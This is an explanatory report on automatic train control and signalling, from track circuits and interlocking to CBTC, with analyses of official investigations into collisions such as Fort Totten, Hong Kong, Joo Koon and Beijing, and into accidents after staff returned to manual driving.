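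Robinson wrote that any error would be "in behalf of safety" and that a false clear, in which an occupied track reads as empty, was impossible (Roma, *William Robinson and the track circuit*, 2022). The second claim was too strong, because rust between wheel and rail can keep the relay switched on under a train. Later designs made false clears less likely. On the Washington Metro, for example, the receiver accepted only a coded signal of sufficient strength, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010).

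### Interlocking

Interlocking ensures that the points ahead are set correctly and that no other train has permission to cross, neither of which a track circuit can establish. Suppose two branches merge into one track, and each has a signal. The first signal can clear only if the points are set for its branch, and once it clears, it locks them there. The second signal can clear only with the points set the other way, so it has to stay at danger until the first train has passed and the lock releases.

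London's Victoria line, which opened in 1968, used mechanical interlocking driven by compressed air. Each signal and set of points had its own shaft, and the shafts physically blocked one another. *Victoria Line Signalling Principles* (Smith, 1966), by a London Transport engineer, describes a further check at junctions. If the equipment could no longer confirm the position of the points, the track stopped sending trains permission to run at full speed, and a train already passing the junction signal would brake.

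Another machine chose the routes. It read the timetable from holes in a roll of plastic, similar to a pianola roll (O'Flaherty, Jones and Glover, 2019, *Victoria Line*), and checked the time and the identity of the approaching train. If the train's identity didn't match the timetable, a bell alerted the line's supervisor. If the supervisor did nothing for a minute, the machine set the route that matched the train's identity.

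Smith called these "non-safety circuits" because they could only request a route. The interlocking had to check that the route was safe before any points moved or signal cleared. A mistake in the timetable roll could send a train down the wrong branch, but it could not set a route that conflicted with another train's.

### Three blocks and a stopped train

The Victoria line's track circuits also carried speed commands. Equipment interrupted the current in the rails a set number of times a minute, and coils at the front of the train picked up the pulses. A rate of 420 allowed full speed, and 270 allowed up to 22 mph. A rate of 120 served only to detect trains, which could not read it. If a train received no rate it could read, or exceeded 22 mph at a rate of 270, its emergency brakes came on.

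Engineers divide the line into blocks, each with its own track circuit. In a simplified version of Smith's rule, a block gets 420 if the next two blocks are clear, 270 if only the next one is, and 120 otherwise. Suppose a train has stopped just beyond blocks A, B and C, and another approaches through A.

| Block | Clear blocks ahead | Code | Effect on the approaching train |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two (B and C) | 420 | May run at full speed |
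| B | One (C) | 270 | May run at up to 22 mph |
| C | None | 120 | Emergency brakes |

If the train enters B at full speed, its emergency brakes come on immediately, and it has the length of B and C to stop. If it enters B at 22 mph but fails to stop before C, it has only the length of C to stop.

The blocks therefore have to be long enough for trains to stop safely. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate. London Transport assumed an emergency braking rate of 12% of gravity in tunnels, included a 30% safety factor, and assumed a speed of 25 mph for trains limited to 22. On level track that gives 53 metres, or 69 with the factor applied to the distance, so C must be at least 69 metres long. If full speed were 50 mph, B and C together would need to be four times as long, 276 metres. These lengths are safe only if the brakes and rails provide the assumed braking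 rate.

The emergency brakes should not come on in normal service. A short length of rail before a signal at danger carried a separate tone that made the train stop with its ordinary brakes. Other tones on the approach to each station set target speeds, using 100 cycles per second for each mile per hour, so 3,500 cycles per second meant 35 mph. A train braked harder if it was above the target speed and eased off the brakes if it was below. This simple feedback loop stopped trains within five feet of the mark.

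### Protection, operation and supervision

The Victoria line put these two jobs in separate units on the train. A "safety box" read the codes and held the brakes off only while the train was within the speed limit. An "autodriver" followed the tones and handled acceleration, coasting and braking. The safety box would now be called automatic train protection (ATP), and the autodriver automatic train operation (ATO). Automatic train supervision (ATS) sets routes and adjusts the service to the timetable, as the machine with the plastic roll did.

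In Washington, ATO ran each train at the lowest of three speeds: the ATP limit, the speed ATS requested and the speed needed to stop at the next station. If these were 55, 45 and 30 mph, the train ran at 30. If the ATP limit then fell to zero because of a train ahead, the train had to stop. Control centre staff could change the ATS speed but not the ATP limit, according to the NTSB.

ATP and the interlocking are the safety-critical parts. ATO and ATS mainly affect punctuality, comfort and capacity. Washington's designers also made door control part of ATP, presumably because a door that opens away from a platform can kill someone.

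The separation made the non-safety parts easier to change. By the early 2000s London Underground had replaced the autodriver twice but still used the original safety box, according to O'Flaherty and colleagues, who work for the company that supplied the line's newer signalling. They say the box was kept because upgrading it would have taken considerable engineering effort. A learned driving program would be easiest to introduce as a replacement for the autodriver.

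Supervision has become more active since then. The line now runs 36 trains an hour at peak times, one every 100 seconds, so a bag caught in a door can upset the timetable. To recover from delays, software adjusts the timetable in steps as small as one second. Like SCOOT, it makes frequent small corrections rather than switching to a whole new plan.

### From a driver to an empty cab

The railway industry describes how much of the driving is automatic with grades of automation, abbreviated GoA.

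| Grade | Who or what drives between stations | Staff on the train |
|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | A driver, within limits that ATP enforces | Driver |
| GoA2 | ATO | Driver in the cab, who usually starts the train and takes over after a fault |
| GoA3 | ATO | Attendant, who need not be in the cab |
| GoA4 | ATO | None required |

The Victoria line opened with what is now called GoA2 operation. The driver closed the doors and pressed two start buttons, and the train ran automatically to the next station. Google Arts & Culture's *The Victoria Line*, drawing on Transport for London's archives, calls it the world's first automatic passenger railway. That description is fair for a whole new line, but London Transport had been carrying passengers on automatic trains between Hainault and Woodford since April 1964.

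A single train can also switch between grades. In 2009 Washington's trains had an automatic mode, a manual mode with ATP and a manual mode without it. Operators used manual mode without ATP only when faulty equipment ruled out the other two, so a breakdown could leave a train with no automatic speed protection. The Victoria line had a stricter fallback. A driver who took over could go no faster than 22 mph if the train was receiving a code from the track, or 10 mph if it wasn't, and the emergency brakes enforced both limits.

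Fully driverless (GoA4) metros have spread quickly. At the end of 2018, the world had 64 GoA4 lines totalling 1,026 km, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) from UITP, the international public transport association. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) puts the total at the end of 2023 at 2,279 km in 60 cities, or 11% of all metro track. The news agency Xinhua (2026) reports that China alone had 1,925 km of GoA4 line by 30 June 2026, equal to about 84% of the world total at the end of 2023.

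The United States has far less driverless rail. Honolulu runs a driverless line, and officials in Washington recently advanced a plan that could fully automate the Red Line, according to Fortune's *The transit world is where innovation goes to die* (2026).

The spread of driverless metros is good evidence that closed-loop control can work without staff on board, but all the control systems described here are rule-based.

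### Letting the protected space move

A track circuit shows only which block a train is in. Suppose a block is 300 metres long and the rear of a train is 290 metres into it. The whole block counts as occupied, so the train behind can't use those 290 metres. Shorter blocks waste less track but need more equipment. The Victoria line's designers put several short blocks around each station, so that the protected space behind a departing train shrank in steps. In Smith's example, this saved the next train 25 seconds.

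Communications-based train control (CBTC) can remove the steps. The standard from IEEE (2025), an engineering association, defines it by three features: precise location of trains without track circuits, continuous two-way data links, and processors on the trains and beside the track. The processors must be able to carry out ATP, while ATO and ATS are optional. The control loop typically works like this:

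1. A computer on the train calculates its position, often by counting wheel turns and correcting the count at markers in the track.
2. The train sends its position by radio to a zone controller, a computer responsible for one stretch of line.
3. The zone controller calculates a movement authority for each train, which ends short of the nearest obstacle, such as the train ahead or a set of unlocked points.
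4. The computer on board calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time, and brakes if the train exceeds it.

As the train ahead moves, the zone controller extends the authority of the one behind. Engineers call this a moving block, unlike the fixed blocks of a track circuit. The controller has to allow for errors in the reported positions. In the example above, if the position of the leading train's rear could be wrong by 10 metres, the next train could use 280 of the 290 metres that a fixed block wastes. At 50 mph, the trains could run about 12 seconds closer together. Real systems include other margins, so they gain somewhat less.

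### What the software has to get right

CBTC depends more on stored information than older systems do. Washington's speed commands used only the current readings of the track circuits. If a circuit stopped detecting a train, the system no longer accounted for the train, even if the circuit had detected it a second before. A CBTC zone controller can keep a record of every train, and if a train stops reporting its position, the controller can continue to protect the space where that train might be. But after a restart, the controller has to recover or rebuild this record before it lets any train move. Recovery can fail, as it did when the computer on the Cambrian Coast line lost its speed restrictions in a restart.

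The radio link is easier to make safe. If it fails, a train can continue to the end of its last movement authority and then has to stop. This is safe as long as the zone controller doesn't give the same track to another train in the meantime. The stop causes delay, and a fault in the whole radio network could stop every train on the line.

Database errors can be harder to notice. The onboard computer needs a map of gradients, speed limits and marker positions to calculate a braking curve. If an engineer enters a limit of 80 km/h where it should be 30, every train that uses the map will enforce the wrong limit. The Victoria line's newer trains carry three ATP units and require two to agree, which protects them if one unit breaks but would not help if all three held the same wrong map.

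Trains also have to pass from one zone controller to the next. A movement authority that crosses the boundary depends on information from both controllers, and the second has to start protecting the train before the first stops, so that the train is never left unprotected. *A Functional Safety Analysis Approach for Analyzing CBTC System* (Zhao, Tang and Yan, 2009) analyzes the zone controller because its failures directly affect train safety.

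Partly for such reasons, railways have kept the older technology. Many CBTC lines still use track circuits to detect trains, according to Roma. Track circuits can detect a train whose radio has failed, but keeping them means maintaining two systems.

### Why a missed train is worse than a missed queue

If SCOOT misses a queue at a road junction, drivers wait longer, but the conflict monitor still works because it doesn't use the cars' positions. Drivers can also see one another and brake. ATP, by contrast, keeps trains apart by locating them, so safety depends on the closed loop itself, and a measurement error can be deadly.

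Washington's track circuit equipment sent speed commands only into blocks where it detected a train. If it failed to detect a train, that train received no command and its limit fell to zero, as the designers intended. But the system then treated the block as empty, so the train behind could receive a command to keep going, and its ATP would enforce a limit that was far too high. A failure to detect a stopped train led to the 2009 collision near Fort Totten station that killed nine people.

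## Investigations of collisions in which train control failed

Official investigators have traced collisions under automatic train control to false readings, missing data, incompatibility between old and new signalling, and rails too slippery for the brakes. In most of the cases below, the equipment followed its rules but used wrong information about the track. Signs of several of the failures had appeared earlier in logs or reports, but nobody followed them up.

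### Fort Totten: a stopped train disappears

In 2009 the Washington Metro was replacing track circuit parts from the 1970s. Early on 17 June, a crew working north of Fort Totten station installed a new impedance bond, a device that connects a track circuit's cables to the rails. To make the circuit show the empty track as clear, the crew had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, which was well within the design limits.

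At 55% power, according to the NTSB, stray pulses from the transmitter's amplifier, known as parasitic oscillation, became strong enough to interfere with train detection. The pulses spread through the metal equipment racks to the receiver, which should pick up only the signal that has passed along the rails. Because the pulses were synchronized with that signal, the receiver indicated that the track was empty. A train's wheels could not block the pulses because they never entered the rails. In later tests, the oscillation did not prevent train detection at 30% or 60% power. On other equipment, it could appear after either an increase or a decrease in power, so technicians could not rely on turning the power down to prevent it.

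For five days the circuit missed almost every train. Each undetected train lost its speed command and began to slow, but had enough momentum to reach the next block, where a working circuit detected it and restored the command. Operators didn't report this because brief losses of speed commands were common when trains ran close together.

On the afternoon of 22 June, a train stopped inside the faulty block:

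1. Train 214 entered the block at about 25 mph, although its limit was 45. Its operator was driving by hand and following another train closely.
2. Part of train 214 was still in the previous block, where the system could detect it. The limit for train 112 behind it therefore fell from 55 mph to zero at 4:56:41 p.m., and train 112 stopped.
3. Train 214 moved fully into the faulty block, and the system lost it. Its own speed command disappeared, and it stopped before reaching the next block.
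4. At 4:57:20 the system sent train 112 a command for 55 mph. The train was in automatic mode, so it accelerated.
5. A curve and a fence hid train 214 until it was too late to stop. The operator of train 112 pressed the emergency brake, but the trains collided about 48 seconds after the command.

Nine people died, including the operator of train 112, and emergency services took 52 others to hospital. The front car of train 112 lost about 84% of its length. The NTSB had advised Metro in 2006 to retire or strengthen cars of this type, and it concluded that Metro's failure to do so had made the injuries more severe and increased the number of deaths.

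The operator of train 214 was breaking Metro's rules by driving manually, but the NTSB did not count this as a cause. The circuit failed to detect trains in either mode, and congestion could have made an automatic train enter the block just as slowly.

Control centre staff had little chance of noticing the problem. Their software raised about 8,000 track circuit alarms a week, or one every 75 seconds. About 3,000 of these concerned blocks that failed to show a train. The software classed the alarms as minor and deleted them without requiring anyone to acknowledge them.

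### The test that never became routine

Metro engineers had seen the same kind of failure four years earlier. On 7 June 2005, a routing mistake held up trains in the tunnel between Foggy Bottom and Rosslyn, and a track circuit failed to detect a stopped train. The next train was running automatically, but its operator saw the stopped train and halted about 50 feet short of it. When the queue moved up, the second train stopped in the same block and also went undetected. The operator of the train behind it used the emergency brakes and stopped about 20 feet away.

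About an hour and a half later, an engineer overheard colleagues discussing the emergency braking and asked for the data. He and two others identified the faulty circuit but never established the cause. They suspected an electrical fault between two cables, and Metro replaced every part of the circuit. An engineer kept the old modules and examined them, but his analyser could not measure frequencies high enough to show the oscillation, which tests on the same modules revealed in 2009. Metro's records also showed that the circuit had been intermittently failing to detect trains since at least October 1988, almost 17 years before the near-collisions.

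The engineers worked out how to detect such a failure. Technicians test a track circuit by laying a conductor called a shunt across the rails to simulate a train's axle. The Rosslyn circuit could pass this test at its ends and still fail to detect a train in the middle, so a bulletin of 19 June 2005 called for technicians to test the middle as well. After the Fort Totten crash, investigators interviewed five technicians and a supervisor, and none of them knew about the bulletin.

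In NTSB tests at Fort Totten, the circuit never detected a shunt in the middle. The leader of the installation crew said they had tested three points, but the NTSB doubted that the middle was one of them. Maintenance staff tested the circuit soon afterwards, but only near the transmitter, where it still worked. Anyone who had followed the 2005 bulletin would have found the failure days before the crash.

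The circuit had also been switching between occupied and clear with no train nearby. The crew leader reported this before going off duty, and the maintenance centre opened a work order, but nobody acted on it. A supervisor told investigators that he would have shut down a doubtful circuit, but that "the mentality now is move trains".

After Rosslyn, the engineers also wrote a program to search past records for trains that track circuits had stopped detecting. It assumed that a four-car train needs at least three seconds to clear a block after entering the next one. If a block cleared sooner, its circuit had probably lost the train. The engineers recommended running the program once a month, but Metro could not produce any record that anyone had done so.

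A monthly check would have had only about a one-in-six chance of falling in the five days before the crash. But another circuit near Fort Totten had repeatedly failed to detect trains since December 2007, and regular checks would very probably have found that fault. This might have led engineers to discover the oscillation before the crash.

Late in 2009 Metro tested 1,482 track circuits and found the type of oscillation seen at Fort Totten in 82 of them. It judged the oscillation strong enough to need correction in eight. The designers' safety analysis, a 1980 study of how trains might collide, had not examined how a track circuit might fail, so it could not have identified this hazard.

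### Wenzhou: a green signal after a fuse failed

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in eastern China, killing 40 people and injuring 172 (Yang and Cao, 2012, *Has the Wenzhou Train Crash Derailed China's High-Speed Railway Plan?*). The Chinese government's report found that a fuse had failed in an LKD2-T1 signalling unit and that a signal then showed a false green. Railway Gazette, summarising the report, added that the failure appeared to have disabled train detection.

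In Robinson's track circuit of 1872, a loss of power set the signal to danger. At Wenzhou a failed fuse had the opposite effect, which suggests that the fault lay in the design of the unit. According to Han (2012), the official report also blamed serious design flaws, along with inadequate safety procedures and a poor response to the failure.

A station technician had noticed three malfunctioning signals in the area but missed a fourth, the one showing the false green. A false green is hard to spot because it looks like normal operation.

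### Hong Kong: a crossover missing from the standby computer

At 2:44 a.m. on 18 March 2019, two trains collided at Central station in Hong Kong while the metro operator, MTR, was rehearsing with a new CBTC system on the Tsuen Wan line. The line was closed to passengers for the night. The trains collided on a crossover, a link between parallel tracks, as one arrived at 19 km/h and the other left at 31 km/h. Both drivers went to hospital and left the same day.

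The city's Electrical and Mechanical Services Department (EMSD) investigated. Signalling systems of this kind usually have two zone controllers, one active and one on standby with the same data. According to EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), MTR had asked for a third to meet its strict targets for keeping trains running.

Bad data that disabled the first two controllers could also have disabled the third, so the designers had the active controller copy only part of its data to that one. The omitted data included the conflict zones, which are places such as crossovers where only one train may be at a time. When the third controller took over, it was supposed to rebuild them from its own stored data and fresh readings from trackside equipment.

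A programming error prevented this. After a code change in July 2017, the third controller no longer ran the routine that combined the two sets of data. On the night of the collision, MTR simulated a failure of both main controllers with 34 trains on the line. The third controller took over without a conflict zone for the Central crossover, so it allowed both trains to enter. One driver pressed the emergency stop button, but too late to prevent the collision.

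The designers tried to avoid a common-cause failure, and their precaution required the routine that failed. Their documents listed other data that the controllers should not copy but did not mention conflict zones, so the people who later checked the software had no written requirement to check this part against. The contractor also never fully simulated conflicting routes with the third controller in charge. After the accident, simulators running the same software reproduced the collision, and EMSD thought that fuller simulation beforehand might have revealed the error.

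MTR had received warnings about the software in general. An independent safety assessor reported weaknesses in October 2018. In February and March 2019, the assessor wrote that the system did not appear to comply fully with international standards and that the likelihood of an unsafe incident was unacceptably high. MTR postponed passenger service by six months but continued the rehearsals.

The assessor had to judge whether the system was ready for passengers, not whether it was ready for tests with trains. A consultancy working for EMSD found that people had misread a PowerPoint presentation as permission to hold the rehearsal. EMSD also advised MTR not to rely too heavily on its contractor.

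Waiting for the new software version due in May 2019 might not have helped. It included no fix for the error because nobody knew about it. EMSD saw a slight chance that the contractor would have found the error while preparing or reviewing that version, but its outside experts saw no evidence for this. One of them, Roderick Smith of Imperial College London, thought it difficult and perhaps impossible to test complex software offline for everything that could happen.

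The new system was still not in service almost seven years later. RTHK's *New Tsuen Wan Line signalling system to go live Mar 15* (2026) reported that each train had completed at least 200 km of test runs over 18 months. Distance alone is weak evidence that the system has no error like the one in 2019, which mattered only after two controllers had failed, so it matters more which failures the tests include.

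The 2017 incident on the Cambrian Coast line had a similar origin. A restart lost the temporary speed restrictions. In both cases, the software could not determine whether a restriction was missing or none was needed.

### Joo Koon: where old and new signalling met

In 2017 Singapore's East-West Line used CBTC on the new Tuas West Extension and its old signalling equipment on the rest of the line. On the morning of 15 November, one train ran into another at Joo Koon, the last station before the extension.

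The CBTC software put a protective zone, which officials called a "bubble", around each train. According to The Straits Times (2017), the first train lost its bubble when it passed a trackside device at Clementi. The old signalling didn't need the bubble, so the train ran safely east towards Pasir Ris and back again. It became unprotected only when it reached the part of the line that used the new system. Torque, a Singapore motoring magazine, reported that a trackside circuit was incompatible with CBTC.

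The train should have had a second layer of protection. In *LTA's explanation raises more questions than answers*, a reading of the transport authority's findings, the Singaporean politician Giam (2017) pointed out that the train had two protective "bubbles" and lost the first as it left its depot. A second layer adds much less safety if a train can stay in service after losing the first.

At about 8:18 a.m. the first train stopped at Joo Koon to let its passengers off because of a signalling anomaly. The second train stopped 10.7 metres behind it, then moved forward and hit it, according to Bernama's *Train was run inadvertently without software protection* (2017). In a preliminary finding quoted in Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*, the authority said that the second train had registered the first as having three cars instead of six. This error would place the rear of the first train three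 car lengths too far forward, so the track under its last three cars would appear empty.

The collision injured 37 people, all of whom left hospital within a week. In *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, Khaw (2018) blamed software logic that did not account for a particular combination of failures arising from running two signalling systems on one line.

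Two days later, in *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2018), Khaw added that the failures had to occur in a specific order that the supplier, Thales, had not foreseen. Drivers and control centre staff didn't know that a bubble could disappear. Khaw said the second driver could have switched to a restricted manual mode if they had known. The driver could not apply the emergency brakes in time.

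Thales had a long record with this type of system. In a *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (2019), Khaw said that 86 metros in 40 countries used it, including the Tsuen Wan line in Hong Kong, and that each had software tailored to local needs. Both accidents began in parts specific to the local railway (the third controller in Hong Kong and the link to the old signalling in Singapore), so years of safe running elsewhere are weak evidence that such parts are safe.

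Singapore separated the two sections of the line after the collision, and passengers had to take a bus between them. By May 2019 the whole line used CBTC. Thales also set up a simulation laboratory in the city, where the authority and the operator could test new software before using it on trains.

### Beijing: normal brakes on snowy rails

On 14 December 2023, a train on Beijing's Changping line ran into a stationary one during snowfall. Nobody died, but 130 people broke bones. The Beijing municipal government's official accident report, *北京地铁昌平线“12·14”列车追尾事故调查报告* (2024), found no fault in the signalling equipment.

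The line used communications-based train control (CBTC). Because of the snow, drivers were controlling the trains by hand, while automatic train protection (ATP) enforced the limits. One train's wheels slipped, and the train dropped into a restricted mode and stopped. A dispatcher told the train behind it to stop between stations, and another dispatcher held a third train at Xi'erqi station. Within a minute, the dispatchers released the third train without telling its driver that a train was standing on the line ahead. The table traces the third train's movements.

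| Distance to the stationary train | Speed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 695 m | 93.7 km/h | The recommended speed began to fall and an alarm sounded, but the driver didn't brake |
| 586 m | 93.2 km/h | A second alarm sounded |
| 524 m | About 93 km/h | The driver braked |
| 519 m | 93.0 km/h | ATP applied the emergency brakes |
| 346 m | 84.9 km/h | The train was still slowing |
| 0 m | 48.6 km/h | The trains collided |

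On dry, level track, the train would have slowed by 1.2 metres per second every second and stopped in about 401 metres, leaving more than 100 metres to spare. On the snowy rails it slowed by only 0.459 metres per second every second, which lengthened the stopping distance to about 820 metres. A designer using the 30% safety factor that London Transport used on the Victoria line would have allowed only about 520 metres.

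The investigators criticised the driver for not braking at the first alarm. Earlier braking would have made the collision much less violent but probably would not have prevented it. At the braking rate the train achieved, it would still have been moving at roughly 20 km/h after 695 metres.

The trains' logs recorded that 12 of the 35 trains that used this stretch between 5 p.m. and the collision shortly before 7 p.m. had slipped. The metro company had told drivers to slow down as appropriate but had not specified where or by how much. The signalling supplier's manual excluded severe weather from the conditions that the system protected against and left the operator to write rules for it. The standards in force when the city bought the system did not require such protection.

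### False inputs, missing data and wrong assumptions

The table includes the near-collisions at Rosslyn and the Cambrian line incident, in which no trains collided.

| Case | Deaths | What failed | Origin | Missed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosslyn, 2005 | 0 | Train detection | Design and maintenance | Trains missing from records since 1988 |
| Fort Totten, 2009 | 9 | Train detection | Design and maintenance | The Rosslyn near-collisions and a flickering circuit |
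| Wenzhou, 2011 | 40 | Signalling unit with a failed fuse | Design | Faults in nearby signals |
| Cambrian line, 2017 | 0 | Upload of speed restrictions | Design and lost data | None visible, because the display showed the restrictions as loaded |
| Joo Koon, 2017 | 0 | Protective zone around a train | Software design and an incompatible circuit | Loss of the first of two protective zones |
| Hong Kong, 2019 | 0 | Data for a crossover | Programming error and incomplete testing | The safety assessor's criticisms |
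| Beijing, 2023 | 0 | Stopping distance | Design assumption and operating rules | 12 of 35 trains slipping |

None of these collisions was caused by a bad decision from the software that drives trains or adjusts the timetable. At Fort Totten, ATO accelerated the train, but only because ATP allowed it to.

It is harder to say whether the rules in the protection layer were wrong. At Rosslyn, Fort Totten and Wenzhou, false information about the track made dangerous movements appear safe. On the Cambrian line and in Hong Kong, the rules were sound, but the computers had lost the data they needed to apply them.

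At Joo Koon, however, the written logic was wrong, because it could remove a train's protection in circumstances its designers had not foreseen. The braking rule in Beijing suited dry rails but not snow. Fort Totten arguably belongs with these two, because it is a poor rule to stop tracking a train as soon as one circuit stops detecting it, even if that was common practice when engineers designed the system.

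A learned driving program under the same ATP would probably have made little difference in most of these cases. Snow is a possible exception, because a program that learned to save time by running as close as possible to the ATP limit would leave less room for error when that limit was too high.

Using a learned component for protection would be much riskier. It could receive the same false readings, and its training data would probably also lack the situations that surprised the engineers at Joo Koon. Learning could still help to detect faults, such as a vanished train or rails becoming slippery, but simpler methods were already available. The three-second rule could find vanished trains, and a count of slipping trains would have shown the danger in Beijing, but the larger problem in both cities was that nobody used the data in time.

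Repairs to a learned controller would also be harder to check. In Hong Kong, investigators could identify one routine that failed to run. If a neural network had allowed both trains onto the crossover, engineers could have retrained it, but they would have needed to show that the retraining had not made another crossover unsafe.

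## Accidents and operations after a return to manual driving

When an automatic railway breaks down, staff usually have to move the trains themselves. They often do it without the equipment that normally keeps trains apart, following procedures they rarely practise and orders they hear by radio or telephone. Trains collided in Shanghai and Kuala Lumpur in these conditions. But a fatal collision near Washington in 1996 followed a decision to keep trains in automatic mode during a snowstorm, so switching to manual driving is not always the more dangerous choice.

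### What staff lose when they take over

Manual driving can take place with full automatic protection, with none, or with something in between. The table shows the modes on the Washington Metro in 2004, as described in the NTSB's *Collision Between Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Trains* (2006).

| Mode | Who or what drives | Automatic train protection (ATP) | What keeps trains apart |
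|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic train operation (ATO) | Full | ATP |
| 2, level 1 | Operator | Full speed supervision | ATP |
| 2, level 2 | Operator, normally at up to 15 mph | Partial | On the main line, a block granted by the control centre |
| 3 | Operator | None | A block granted by the control centre |

In the last two rows, a block is a controller's assurance that a stretch of track is clear. Interlocking prevents conflicting routes, but a controller who no longer knows where a train is can give that assurance by mistake.

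Directing trains by telephone takes a lot of work under China's national rules of 2019, which the Beijing municipal government quoted in its report on the Changping line collision. Before staff begin, they must confirm that every train in the area has stopped and know exactly where each one is. The stations at either end of a section then agree on each movement by phone and give it a number. The driver needs a paper permit, only one train may be in the section, and the first train may not exceed 25 km/h.

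Few drivers get much practice at driving without automatic protection. Suppose a line has 200 drivers and ten breakdowns a year in which one of them must do so. Each driver would do it about once in 20 years. Drills can provide more practice, but the Beijing investigators found that the metro company had held none for snow, evacuation between stations or rear-end collisions in the previous three years.

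### Directing trains by voice

On 27 September 2011, construction work at a station on Shanghai's Line 10 cut the power to the signalling. Staff began directing trains by phone. About 40 minutes after the power loss, one train ran into another standing in the tunnel between Laoximen and Yuyuan stations. The collision injured 295 people and killed nobody.

*Negligence cited in subway accident* (Wu, 2011) reports the official findings. One member of staff had ordered the first train to stop in the tunnel, and another had ordered the second to proceed towards it. The dispatcher did not know accurately where the trains were, and station staff broke the rules by accepting the order. The second driver saw the stationary train and braked, but still hit it at 35 km/h. The investigators also blamed faulty installation of the backup power, which had failed before the manual dispatching did.

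Trains on Kuala Lumpur's Kelana Jaya line normally run without drivers, and each has two onboard computers that communicate with the control centre. At 6:26 p.m. on 24 May 2021, one of Train 40's computers failed. Staff emptied the train and sent it towards the depot under automatic control. At 8:13 p.m. the other computer failed, stranding the train between KLCC and Kampung Baru stations. The control centre told a driver to drive it manually to the next suitable station, where staff could reset it to automatic control.

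The driver took Train 40 the wrong way. Meanwhile, controllers were holding Train 81, with 213 passengers, at KLCC to protect Train 40. According to Bernama's *Technical problems, communication failure behind LRT collision, says transport minister* (2021), they released Train 81 without accurate confirmation that Train 40 was back under automatic control. The two trains then headed towards each other and collided. Ang's *Driver of empty train in LRT collision went the wrong way* (2021) reports that 47 people were seriously injured and 166 slightly injured.

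Either mistake alone might have been harmless. If the controllers had kept Train 81 at the station, they would have had more time to notice that Train 40 was going north. The transport minister, Wee Ka Siong, explained in Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) that Train 40's driver should have periodically reported the number of each track section to the controllers but didn't. Those reports were the only replacement for the position data that the computers had stopped sending.

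Isham Ishak, who led the investigation, said that this kind of computer failure is rare and that staff should have had a checklist for it. That seems sensible, since a checklist helps most with a task that people have had little chance to memorise. It would not help much if the radio was unreliable or the controller was too busy to use it.

A Japanese subway came close to a similar accident on 15 March 2010, according to a case summary from the Japan Transport Safety Board. Just after a train left a station, its automatic control braked it to a stop within about 17 metres. The control centre told the driver to switch the system off and continue, but nobody set up the substitute procedure for keeping trains apart. At its destination, the faulty train entered a track where staff had put its replacement. The driver used the emergency brake and stopped about 60 metres short of the other train.

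In each of these cases, the control centre could authorise a train to move but lacked reliable information about the track. The Beijing dispatchers made a similar error in 2023, when they released a held train without telling its driver that another train was standing ahead. Their working rules did not specify in detail when a hold could be lifted. ATP was still active, however, and the collision would probably have been worse without it.

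### Woodley Park: a missing protection that few people knew about

A driver can also lose one protection while keeping the others. On 3 November 2004, an empty Washington Metro train was climbing a 3.72% slope out of Woodley Park station under manual control, which the rules required for empty trains. It rolled back about 2,246 feet in 78 seconds and hit a train at the platform at about 36 mph. Ambulances took about 20 people to hospital.

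ATP was evidently working, because the operator reported frequent overspeed alarms on the trip. But the train was running without rollback protection, which stops a train that starts to move backwards. All of Metro's cars had this protection in automatic mode, but only some recently refurbished ones had it in manual mode, and none of those were on this train. Metro had not given operators a document showing which cars had it in manual mode, and Metro officials at first told the NTSB they believed every car did.

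The operator told investigators that he had applied power to stop the train from rolling back. The NTSB tested similar cars and found that applying power stopped a rollback only at 2 mph or less. On that slope, a freely rolling train would reach 2 mph in about two and a half seconds, ignoring friction. After that, the operator would have needed to brake, which always stopped the train in the tests.

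The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to brake, likely because of reduced alertness, and listed the lack of rollback protection as a contributing factor. He was working an overtime shift from 8 a.m. to 1 p.m. before his usual one from 2 p.m. to 11 p.m. Lack of recent practice is a poor explanation because he had been driving manually on the same trip. A mode that depends on an alert driver is risky even when the driver is experienced, and this operator may not have known that the train would not stop itself from rolling back.

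### Shady Grove: a ban on taking over

Eight years earlier, Metro had tried to avoid manual driving almost entirely. Under a notice of 17 November 1995, controllers could allow it only in an emergency. On the evening of 6 January 1996, snow made the rails slippery, and trains in automatic mode began to run past station platforms. One of the Red Line's two controllers said he asked several times to let operators drive manually and his superintendent refused each time. The superintendent didn't recall the requests but told investigators he would have refused them.

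The NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996) traces what happened to one train on its last three stops:

1. Train T-111 overran Twinbrook station by its full length of four cars, although its top speed on the way there had been limited to 44 mph. The controller told the operator to stay in automatic mode.
2. At Rockville it overran by one car. Equipment at the station was supposed to limit it to 59 mph on the next stretch, but the front car was now beyond the point where it could receive the command. The train reverted to its default limit of 75 mph.
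3. The operator reported that the train was doing 75 mph. The controller acknowledged the message.
4. Near Shady Grove, the controller asked whether the speed had dropped, and the operator replied, "It's down to 35/35." He was probably reading out the two speed limits on his display, because the train was still doing more than 50 mph.
5. The train passed the platform and hit an empty train standing about 470 feet beyond it, at between 22 and 29 mph. The operator died. The two passengers were unhurt.

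At the same braking rate, a train needs about 62% more distance to stop from 75 mph than from 59 mph, so the higher speed can't have helped. But the overrun at Twinbrook shows that snow could keep automatic braking from stopping a train in time even from a much lower speed. The control system also made things worse in a way its operators had little reason to expect, because when a train overran one station, the system removed the speed restriction on the way to the next.

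The NTSB blamed Metro's management and board. They had made automatic operation standard in all weather without fully understanding the system's design, had not let controllers use their own judgement, and had failed to enforce a ban on parking spare trains on the same track as arriving ones. The radio controller told investigators that he didn't feel the situation was an emergency that justified overruling the policy, which would have "put my job on the line".

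The operator could have pressed the emergency stop button, but Metro officials found no skid marks and believed that the impact had pushed the button in. He had started work as a train operator on 1 November 1995, 16 days before the notice, so he could not have had much experience driving passenger trains by hand. His inexperience may have made him slower to intervene, but repeated instructions to stay in automatic mode are an equally plausible explanation.

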